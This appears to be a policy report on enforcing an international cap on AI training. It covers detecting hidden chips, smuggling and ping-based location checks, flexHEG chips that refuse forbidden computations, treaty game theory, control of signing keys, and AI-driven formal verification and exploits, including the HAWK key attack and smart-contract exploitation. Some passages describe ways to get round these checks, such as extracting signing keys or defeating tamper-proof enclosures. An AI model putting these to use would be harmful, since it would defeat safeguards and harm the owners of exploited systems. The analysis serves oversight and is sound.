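*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the tasks of stopping misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. As the amount of computation needed for a breach shrinks, finding hidden chips becomes impractical first, because a smaller hidden facility uses less power, employs fewer people and looks more like an ordinary building. Inspectors can still monitor declared chips one by one and, in the worst case, cut their power. They can also still track new chips, because very few companies can make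 them. For example, only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory.

This table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume:

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 28 hours |
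| **1,000** | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on a hotel or supermarket | 12 days |
| **100** | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 4 months |

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, and a building that size rarely has cooling towers unless it is a data centre. Below 10 megawatts, cooling towers no longer provide this clue. The 10-megawatt threshold is only a rough guide because it rests on one analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres, and an owner who disguises the building may be able to hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

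Satellites are thus good at finding facilities that could break the cap in about a day, but may miss those that would take two weeks. A higher cap would be much easier to police. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations, a threshold that 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach. Scher and colleagues chose a lower cap because nobody knows how much training is dangerous.

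Electricity records have a similar problem. A load of 100 kilowatts is normal for a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million such businesses, inspectors would have 10,000 innocent sites to visit.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres gives the location of about 15 per cent of them. Sales records and company documents cover more chips, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

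Most chips without a known location are probably not hidden, since Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many more, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which would still be enough for a thousand clusters of 1,000 chips.

### Smuggling and location checks

Some owners already have a reason to hide their chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. At that estimate, one per cent of the smuggled computing power, in a single building, could perform 10²⁴ operations in under two days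 and would probably fall below the satellite limit.

Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-authored a report on the problem from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise said that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is a chance to divert it.

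Feldgoise and his colleagues compared ways to check where exported chips are and judged that only physical inspections and ping-based checks are currently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, takes at least 25 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer.

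This reasoning holds only if the key that signs the replies stays inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave it on a computer in Singapore and send the chip to China. If a chip never replies, inspectors can't tell where it has gone, though they do learn that something may be wrong.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had earlier estimated that setting up such a system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. The Chip Security Act, a proposed US law, would require location checks, but Nvidia has been reluctant to endorse it, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

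Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he thinks preventing it completely would be impossible. That is a reasonable aim for export controls, because every chip stopped helps. A cap on training needs stricter enforcement, because a single hidden cluster could break it. Location checks also do little about chips that smugglers have already delivered, since their owners can refuse to install the necessary software.

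### Three inspections or seven

Nuclear negotiators also had to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than findings from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such intrusive inspections.

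Choosing the number of random checks in a training agreement would involve a similar judgement. Negotiators can calculate that 300 checks leave a 5 per cent chance of missing a certain kind of cheating, but they would still have to decide whether that chance is acceptable. The calculation works for a log but not for hidden data centres, because nobody can draw a random sample of them. If a search finds none, there may be none, or they may be well hidden.

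*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns against designing verification around the worst case, and notes that political obstacles have limited nuclear verification more than technology has. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material in time for governments to respond, rather than to account for every gram. An AI agreement could likewise define how much hidden computing power matters and how quickly inspectors must find it. Inspectors would have little time under a cap of 10²⁴ operations, since 10,000 hidden H100s could reach that cap in little more than a day, and the developer could then copy the trained model elsewhere.

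More inspection also exposes more secrets. Daley cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that reassures one side can reveal the other's weaknesses. Hashes and zero-knowledge proofs reduce this problem for work in declared data centres. They help less when an inspector asks to enter a military building that may contain AI chips. Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. This would make the agreement easier for governments to accept, but a government that planned to cheat would probably do it at one of those sites.

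## AI chips that refuse forbidden computations

An AI chip that blocked forbidden computations would enforce a limit on training even inside a military building that inspectors may not enter. The most developed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, an idea of David "davidad" Dalrymple at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) present it as a substitute for the neutral referee that rival states can't agree on. But Aarne and Petrie (2025) conclude in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a treaty that blocks breaches may be less stable than one that only detects them.

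### Counting operations inside a sealed box

FlexHEG adds a small second processor, called the guarantee processor, and a tamper-resistant enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can read, encrypt or stop data passing between them. The enclosure surrounds both the chip and the guarantee processor, so the owner can't simply cut the guarantee processor out.

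To enforce a cap on training, the guarantee processors have to add up the work of thousands of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sketches a method in which each processor logs the operations its own chip has performed and attaches the log to any data the chip sends out. The receiving processor copies those entries into its own log. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each processor kept only a single total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. With a separate entry for each chip, the log shows 2,000 and 1,000, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. Once the total behind a model reaches the cap, the processors block further training.

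The log tracks a model across runs, so a developer can't escape the cap by splitting a long run into shorter ones. The developer could still try to pass off a half-trained model as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the processors accept large batches of outside data only if somebody published their hash, for example on a blockchain, three months earlier. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, a run of 10²⁷ would then need ten stages, and the nine waits between them would take more than two years.

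The enclosure might contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes if somebody drills through it. A verification agreement only requires that tampering leave marks for inspectors to find. A chip that enforces rules has to disable itself before the attacker gets in, by erasing its keys or sending a damaging voltage through its own circuits. It needs a battery to do this when unplugged, and the enclosure must still let out up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, at an unknown cost per chip. An attacker would have to open many chips to evade a training cap, but might need to open only one to steal a powerful model.

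A chip can check only the computation itself, not the owner's intent. Searching a program for weaknesses looks the same whether the owner means to repair them or exploit them, so no rule on the chip can allow one and forbid the other. Rich noticed the same limit in devices that prevent crime, since most crimes depend on intent. Developers could also train several smaller networks separately, each under the cap, and combine them into one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large network, and a lower cap could allow for the difference.

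### Rules that expire

Rules for AI would need frequent revision, so flexHEG stores them in firmware, the chip's built-in software. A group of approvers, probably governments, signs each new version with private keys, and the guarantee processor installs a version only if it has enough valid signatures. Each version expires after a set time, for example three months, and the chip stops working if the owner hasn't installed a new one by then.

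A chip's owner controls which messages reach it, so an owner who expects an order to stop can block it. If the chip instead needs a permission that expires, blocking the renewal causes it to shut down. Petrie and colleagues therefore regard an expiring permission as the only reliable off-switch. The drawback is that an owner can keep using the old rules until they expire. A shorter period would bring in new rules faster but make more work for owners, especially those who keep their chips off the internet and have to carry each update in by hand.

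### Prototypes and timetables

As of late 2026, the complete system is still a proposal. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reported work on a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. They didn't intend the prototype to meet all the security requirements. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne set out a development plan costing $10 million to $100 million. They expected deployment within two to four years if the parts proved easy to fit to existing hardware, and wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centres.

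Building the parts into the chips themselves would be more secure but slower. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in advanced AI development. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between the middle of 2030 and late 2034.

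Dalrymple's original, more ambitious idea was that chips would enforce the agreed rules so reliably that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible, at least for the first versions, because nobody could justify so much trust in an untested enclosure. Inspectors would have to examine some of the chips, which would require a register of owners and locations. They would also have to look for hidden chips that lack the device.

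### Detecting breaches or blocking them

Governments could use flexHEG for two kinds of agreement. Under a verification agreement, owners could run any computation, and their chips would produce signed evidence of what they had run. If a member broke the agreement or refused to show the evidence, the other members would have to respond, probably in part by dropping their own restrictions. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips would block any computation that broke the agreed rules.

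A ruleset works even on people whom punishment doesn't deter. A chip smuggled to a terrorist or a secret government laboratory would still block forbidden training runs. No member could abandon the agreement overnight, because none could rewrite the rules alone. A state with its own chip factories could start making unrestricted chips, but the others would have time to react. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, favour prevention because AI could cause a catastrophe that made any later penalty pointless.

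Two rivals could also start smaller, without a shared rulebook. Each could lock a rule onto its own chips for a fixed period, and the chips could prove to the other side that the owner can't remove it. If the rivals took turns locking a few chips at a time, as in the disarmament scheme that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe, neither would risk much at any step. If both promised to renew the lock well before it expired, a failure to renew would give the other side some warning.

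### When racing doesn't pay

Some critics of AI treaties say each side would be too tempted to break the agreement and race ahead. Aarne and Petrie examine this objection with a simple model of two rival states. If both keep the agreement, each gets a payoff of 1. If one breaks it, a race follows, which ends in catastrophe with probability p. If there is no catastrophe, the state that broke the agreement wins with probability q. Winning is worth U, while losing and catastrophe are worth 0.

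The defector gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe, which has probability 1 − p, and it then wins, which has probability q. Its expected payoff is therefore U × (1 − p) × q, and the agreement holds if this is below 1:

U × (1 − p) × q < 1, or q < 1 ÷ (U × (1 − p))

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if q, its chance of winning, is above 0.74, or odds of about three to one in its favour.

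A defector's best case is certain victory (q = 1). The condition then becomes U × (1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/U. When the risk p is that high, no head start makes racing worthwhile.

| Value of winning (U) | q must be below, if p = 0.1 | q must be below, if p = 0.3 | Agreement holds for every q if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| **2** | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| **3** | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

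Aarne and Petrie print the threshold in the last column as 1/U, which is correct only when U is 2. When U is 3, this formula gives 0.33, but a state that was sure to win would still expect 1.8 from racing at a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe.

The result depends heavily on U, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that is content with what it has would put U near 1, and one that values territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10. Even if the other side noticed a breach at once, leaving the defector no head start and q at about 0.5, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe would not sustain the agreement if U were above 2.2. At a U of 10, the agreement would hold only if the risk exceeded 80 per cent. The model therefore answers the critics only if leaders don't value dominance much more than security.

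Aarne and Petrie start their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume a risk of at least 10 per cent for an uncontrolled race, which could also lead to a great-power war. A leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated will see less reason to comply.

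Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it is. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than see everyone killed. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on q in the first example drops from 0.74 to 0.68.

Getting the leading state to join the agreement may be harder than keeping it in. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, a U of 1.5 and a 10 per cent risk, its expected payoff from racing is 1.08, so it would stay out. It would join if it estimated the risk at more than 17 per cent, or if the weaker state offered concessions that raised the agreement's value to it above 1.08.

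Even when the condition holds, each side has to trust the other, as in the stag hunt. Suppose U is 1.5, p is 0.1 and q is 0.7. Breaking the agreement first is worth 0.95, slightly less than the 1 from mutual compliance. But a state that complies while its rival breaks the agreement gets only 0.41, compared with 0.68 if both break it at once and race on equal terms. Complying is therefore the better choice only if a state is at least 83 per cent confident that its rival will comply too.

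### How blocking can backfire

The type of agreement affects q. Under a verification agreement, a state that catches its rival cheating can start racing immediately because nothing restricts its own chips, so the cheat's head start lasts only as long as detection takes. Under a ruleset agreement, a state might secretly bypass the rules on its own chips. Its rivals may discover this quickly, but their chips would still block the forbidden computations, and they would need time to bypass the rules themselves.

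Suppose the first defector's chance of winning is 55 per cent under verification and 85 per cent under a ruleset. With a U of 1.5 and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, defecting is worth 0.74 under verification and 1.15 under the ruleset, so the ruleset makes a breach worth attempting even though it blocks breaches.

The danger is greatest if the state finds a flaw in the firmware. Opening enclosures removes the restrictions from one chip at a time, but a firmware flaw could let the state remove them from every chip it owns within days. This is one reason to want mathematical proof that the firmware is correct. Once free of the restrictions, the state could refuse to sign any change to the rules, and its rivals would still be bound by them. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make a ruleset unacceptable to major states.

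These figures assume that the attempt to escape the rules succeeds, and a ruleset makes success harder. Suppose that a failed attempt is always detected and starts an even race, worth 0.68 to each side. The attempt is then worthwhile only if the state is more than 69 per cent sure that it will work. But if failed attempts go undetected and the agreement continues, even a small chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. A ruleset therefore also needs good detection of research into breaking the chips and of sabotage in the factory. If inspectors dismantled one finished chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged chips, and a 95 per cent chance if there were 3,000.

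Blocking is the better choice if a few hours of forbidden computation could give one side an unassailable lead, because its rival would respond too late. In 2025 Aarne and Petrie found such a lead implausible, provided that verification works almost in real time. A low cap makes fast breaches easier. The draft treaty's limit is 10²⁴ operations, which 100,000 H100s could pass in about three hours, though passing it wouldn't necessarily give a decisive lead.

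A verification agreement could also collapse suddenly, because all its members would have large numbers of unrestricted chips that they could turn to the banned methods as soon as it failed. This would probably make catastrophe more likely than in a race that had never paused. In the model, the extra danger makes the agreement more stable, because it gives both sides more reason to avoid a breakdown. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the limit on q from 0.74 to 0.83. Nuclear deterrence similarly makes peace more secure by making war worse.

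On balance, Aarne and Petrie expect verification to be more stable, as long as it deals with the risks that led to the agreement. They also suggest a mixture: chips would block a few especially dangerous kinds of training, and developers would share verifiable safety tests for other powerful models.

### Who holds the signing keys

Whoever signs the firmware decides what every chip under the agreement may compute. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, a few major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules, but a majority of them can extend the life of the current version. The extension prevents a shutdown when they can't agree on a new one. With three approvers, the possible arrangements have these weaknesses:

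| Signatures needed | To change the rules | To extend the current rules |
|---|---|---|
| **One of three** | Any approver can impose rules on the others | Any approver can secretly keep old rules for its own chips |
| **Two of three** | Two can impose rules on the third | Two can shut down everyone's chips by refusing |
| **All three** | Any approver can veto a change | Any approver can shut down everyone's chips by refusing |

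The secret extension in the first row works because a chip cannot detect what else its approvers have signed. A government could agree to stricter rules, then sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could report which version they are running, but the government could claim that some had been lost in transit. Another remedy would be to keep each signing key inside a tamper-resistant processor that numbers every signature and won't sign two conflicting versions, though the details still need research.

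A larger group could vote instead. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, a state with only three can't block it, so the others could pass a rule that slows down the type of chip or AI model that state mainly uses. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto. Vetoes make abuse harder, but they also let the approver least worried about a danger decide how strict the rules can be.

If the rules lapsed, every chip would eventually stop, including those that run services people depend on. An approver that had already freed its own chips from the rules could cause a lapse on purpose. Some people might welcome the ability to stop every chip, since AI development could then continue only with the consent of all the major powers. Aarne and Petrie think this could work if it applied only to chips used for research, while chips that run finished models fell back on a simpler set of rules.

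### Licences for particular chips

Under an operating licence, a chip needs a signed, time-limited permission to do some or all of its work. The issuer can therefore single out one owner, whereas a ruleset applies the same rules to everyone. Licences help when chips disappear. For example, a government might falsely report 5,000 chips lost and move them to a secret laboratory. Its rivals would be less worried if those chips had to stop when their licences ran out.

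The licence issuer could also stop the chips of a company it disliked. Aarne and Petrie note that in a country with a largely AI-based military, whoever controls the AI controls the country. A foreign government that could withhold licences for such a military's chips could disarm it.

One safeguard is to let a chip run with a licence from any one of several states, so that it stops only if all of them refuse. But a single friendly government could then keep a violator's chips running. Another option is to replace licences with a location check, in which the chip works only if it is close enough to a trusted server. If the chip doesn't identify itself, the server's operator can't single out one owner, but could still refuse to answer any chip that stays anonymous.

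### Computations that nobody can forbid

Designers could also give every chip a baseline set of computations that it will always perform, whatever the approvers decide, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. When its rules or licence expired, a chip might still work in a small cluster with slow outside connections, or run models that the authorities had previously approved as safe. Governments then couldn't use the system to suppress small models or shut down every use of AI.

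Nobody can revoke the baseline, which protects owners but also makes the baseline hard to repair. A loophole might stay open on every chip that had it, and a model approved as safe might later turn out to be dangerous. Better training methods would also let small clusters do more each year. Petrie and colleagues expect a baseline to be too difficult for early versions of flexHEG. Major states would probably not be satisfied with it, because it would still shut them out of advanced research.

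Approvers could instead restrict future rules in advance, for example by banning any update that makes chips report to the authorities. The chip would then need a precise definition of reporting and a layer of error-free firmware that nobody could change. A simpler restriction is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. Owners could then safely ignore any update they disliked. However, they could also ignore security fixes, and the approvers couldn't tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger. The people who write the rules may also not want to limit their own power.

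The designers argue that governments frightened enough to adopt flexHEG would monitor AI chips even without it, probably more intrusively. This argument defends verification reasonably well, since verification gives governments evidence but no new way to stop a computation. It is weaker for rulesets and licences, because Petrie and colleagues accept that whoever sets the rules could "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the chips.

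### Trusting the chip's maker

A reader commenting on the article by Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse asked, "If you were Xi, would you accept this solution?" Chinese officials already distrust American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. The next month its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches into chips would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit.

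FlexHEG's designers want to publish the whole design and let owners review any information before it leaves the chip. These measures address the charge of a hidden back door better than they address Reber's argument. Petrie and colleagues concede in their 2024 report that an extra processor with extensive access to the AI chip gives attackers another target. Publishing the design also may not reveal every deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two published encryption standards.

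Rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the chip would run only when both processors gave the same answer. Neither bloc could then secretly let a forbidden computation through, but either could stop the chip by making its own processor give a different answer. With three processors and a majority vote, one faulty or hostile processor couldn't stop the chip, though the blocs would have to find a third supplier that each trusted not to side with the other.

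### Chip security bills in Congress

American lawmakers are considering a much simpler control, the location checks in the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In July the Senate's annual defence bill was due to include the act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office.

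The location requirement wouldn't make chips refuse any computation. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let companies comply through regular on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, or ping-based checks. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have demonstrated ping-based checks on Nvidia H100s. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the act, says these checks don't enable government surveillance. That seems fair, since they show only a chip's approximate location.

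Congress has also tried to deter illegal exports. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report them, according to Senator Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

The Chip Security Act could later move closer to flexHEG. The Senate version, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Secretary a year to study tamper prevention and ways to verify what chips are computing. The Secretary could then require further security features within two years after that. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse list control by a single government among the main dangers of such hardware, and under this bill one American official would decide which features exported chips must have.

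## AI that proves code correct and AI that breaks it

The designers of flexHEG want mathematical proof that its firmware is correct. Few projects could afford such proofs until 2026, when AI systems wrote them for widely used software. In the same year an AI system found a weakness in a proposed signature standard that experts had missed for two years. AI is strengthening some guarantees and weakening others, and it matters a lot whether anyone can still repair a device once it is in use.

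### Proving that code does what it should

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof. The proof covers every possible input, not just the ones a test happens to try. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

Suppose a smart contract records how much each user has deposited. Its specification might require that the contract always hold at least the recorded total. The proof first shows that the contract meets this requirement when it is new and empty. It then shows, for each function, that if the requirement held before the function ran, it also holds afterwards and at any point where an outside program can take over. The contract can only reach a new state through these functions, so the requirement always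 holds. The DAO's code would have failed this test because it reduced an investor's balance only after paying out.

According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), writing the specification and constructing the proof both take immense human effort. seL4, a landmark of software verification, is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that keeps other programs apart. Its proofs contain about 20,000 theorems and lemmas. *PROMISE* (2026) reports that for CertiKOS, another verified kernel, people wrote nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code, or almost 30 lines of proof per line of code.

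Even moving seL4's proofs to another type of processor took years. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, announced in April 2024 that it had proved the kernel's code correct on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design. In April 2025 it added a proof that programs can't change data without permission, and in August 2026 it added a proof that they can't learn data without permission.

### What AI proved in 2026

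Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes turning such tests into proofs. The specification requires the compiled program to finish without crashing or misusing memory on every input under 64 megabytes. Claude proved this for 239 entry points in 123 libraries within a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

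OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. That works out at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The proofs are as verbose as the ones people wrote for CertiKOS, but they no longer take an expert years to write. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed, and prepared fixes for them.

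A program that never crashes can still leak secrets. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports proofs that the unmodified code of the messaging app Signal delivers the app's main security properties at the level of machine instructions. One of these is forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. People guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof on their own. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, equal to 0.4 per cent of the length of the proofs, which people still have to read and trust.

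A result in pure mathematics better shows the scale now possible. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after several independently written programs had checked the proof and two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement.

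People could rely on this proof before they understood it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the argument, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still leaves thirteen steps as unproved hypotheses, although his own computer checks of the full proof found no errors. A buyer could likewise rely on a verified chip without following its proof. But Lean's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, and experts had carefully vetted it. Nobody has a comparably short and settled statement of what a messaging app or an AI treaty should do.

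### Flaws in the proof checker

These results depend on the program that checks the proofs, and AI agents have found flaws in that program too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean apparently accepting a few nonsensical lines as a proof of a theorem that took mathematicians over 350 years to prove. The cause was a bug in how Lean splits up text, which Ilunga's team found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, which wasn't in the logic of the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. AI agents found flaws in the kernel as well, and the developers published two reports on them in August.

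The developers responded by having Claude write a new checker and prove it consistent under close human supervision, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The old checker had to check that proof, which is somewhat circular, and a bug in the compiler could still let a false proof through. The team therefore used AI to translate the new checker into a second programming language. A false proof would now have to get past both versions, and two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to contain the same bug.

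So far the defenders seem to be winning. Their advantage was that they could replace the checker as soon as someone found a flaw in it.

### HAWK

A team including researchers at Leiden University designed HAWK, a digital signature scheme, to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signatures now in use. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, then found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

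HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme. They hadn't settled whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that was easy enough to find, and Mythos found one. One of its agents had dismissed the idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

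For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but they would have to be twice as long to give the intended security, which removes much of the reason to choose HAWK. Its designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the result, according to The Hacker News (2026).

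No one was using HAWK to protect anything, and the attack doesn't affect the other candidates. Competitions like NIST's exist to find such weaknesses, and people have found worse ones. SIKE, an earlier candidate, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. But the price of finding them has changed. A government, a large company or a successful thief can easily spend $100,000, and none of them has to publish what it finds.

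Formal verification would not have helped, because the flaw was in HAWK's design. A program proved to follow that design exactly would still have accepted forged signatures. Nobody has proved that the problem behind any practical signature scheme is hard. Blockchains, chip attestation and signed firmware all depend on that hardness, and the main evidence for it is that many clever people have failed to find a shortcut. That evidence is weaker now that a model can find in 60 hours what reviewers missed in two years.

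### Smart contracts as targets

Smart contracts are an obvious target because they hold money and their code is usually public. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) states that smart contracts routinely secure more than $100 billion.

In December 2025 Anthropic published results for ten AI models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Given eight attempts at each contract, the models together broke 207 of them in simulation, taking $550.1 million. This probably overstates their ability to find new flaws, because every contract was known to be vulnerable and the models may have read about some of the attacks in training. In contracts with no known flaws, two models each found two new ones, worth $3,694 in total. One of the models, GPT-5, ran up $3,476 in usage costs, so an attacker would have made only about $200. If the cost fell to a tenth, the profit would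 be over $3,300.

EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm, measures defence as well as attack. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports best scores of 72 per cent for exploiting flaws, 45.6 per cent for detecting them and 41.5 per cent for repairing them. These scores are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and a repair must also leave the contract working. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found faults in the benchmark, including at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. Developers have released much stronger models since February, so all three scores are probably too low for current models.

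### Why the two effects don't cancel out

If both sides only searched for bugs with equally good tools, the attacker would usually win. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and each side's AI has a 90 per cent chance of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs about 90 of them, and the attacker finds about nine of the remaining ten, though one would be enough. The attacker does worse if both tools tend to miss the same flaws. A proof removes a whole class of flaws at once, so even a more capable attacker has none of that class to find. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the verification company Galois, makes this case and argues that security could come to depend on proving flaws absent instead of racing to patch them.

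But an attacker can still exploit anything the proof doesn't cover, starting with gaps in the specification. The contract proven to always hold enough money to cover its records could still credit a thief with a million dollars because of a false price report, and the proof would remain valid as long as the contract held the million. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a company that sells this service, but the Signal proofs support their point, since those proofs depend on 26,000 trusted lines.

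Attackers can also look for flaws in the code around the verified part. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that, over a decade of experience with verified cryptographic software, the large verified components stayed free of bugs, but flaws kept turning up in the unverified code connecting them to everything else.

Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries describe an idealised processor running one thread at a time, so they don't rule out failures caused by threads interfering with each other or by faulty hardware. This gap is serious for a chip that enforces a treaty, because even a perfect proof of its firmware wouldn't show how strong its enclosure is.

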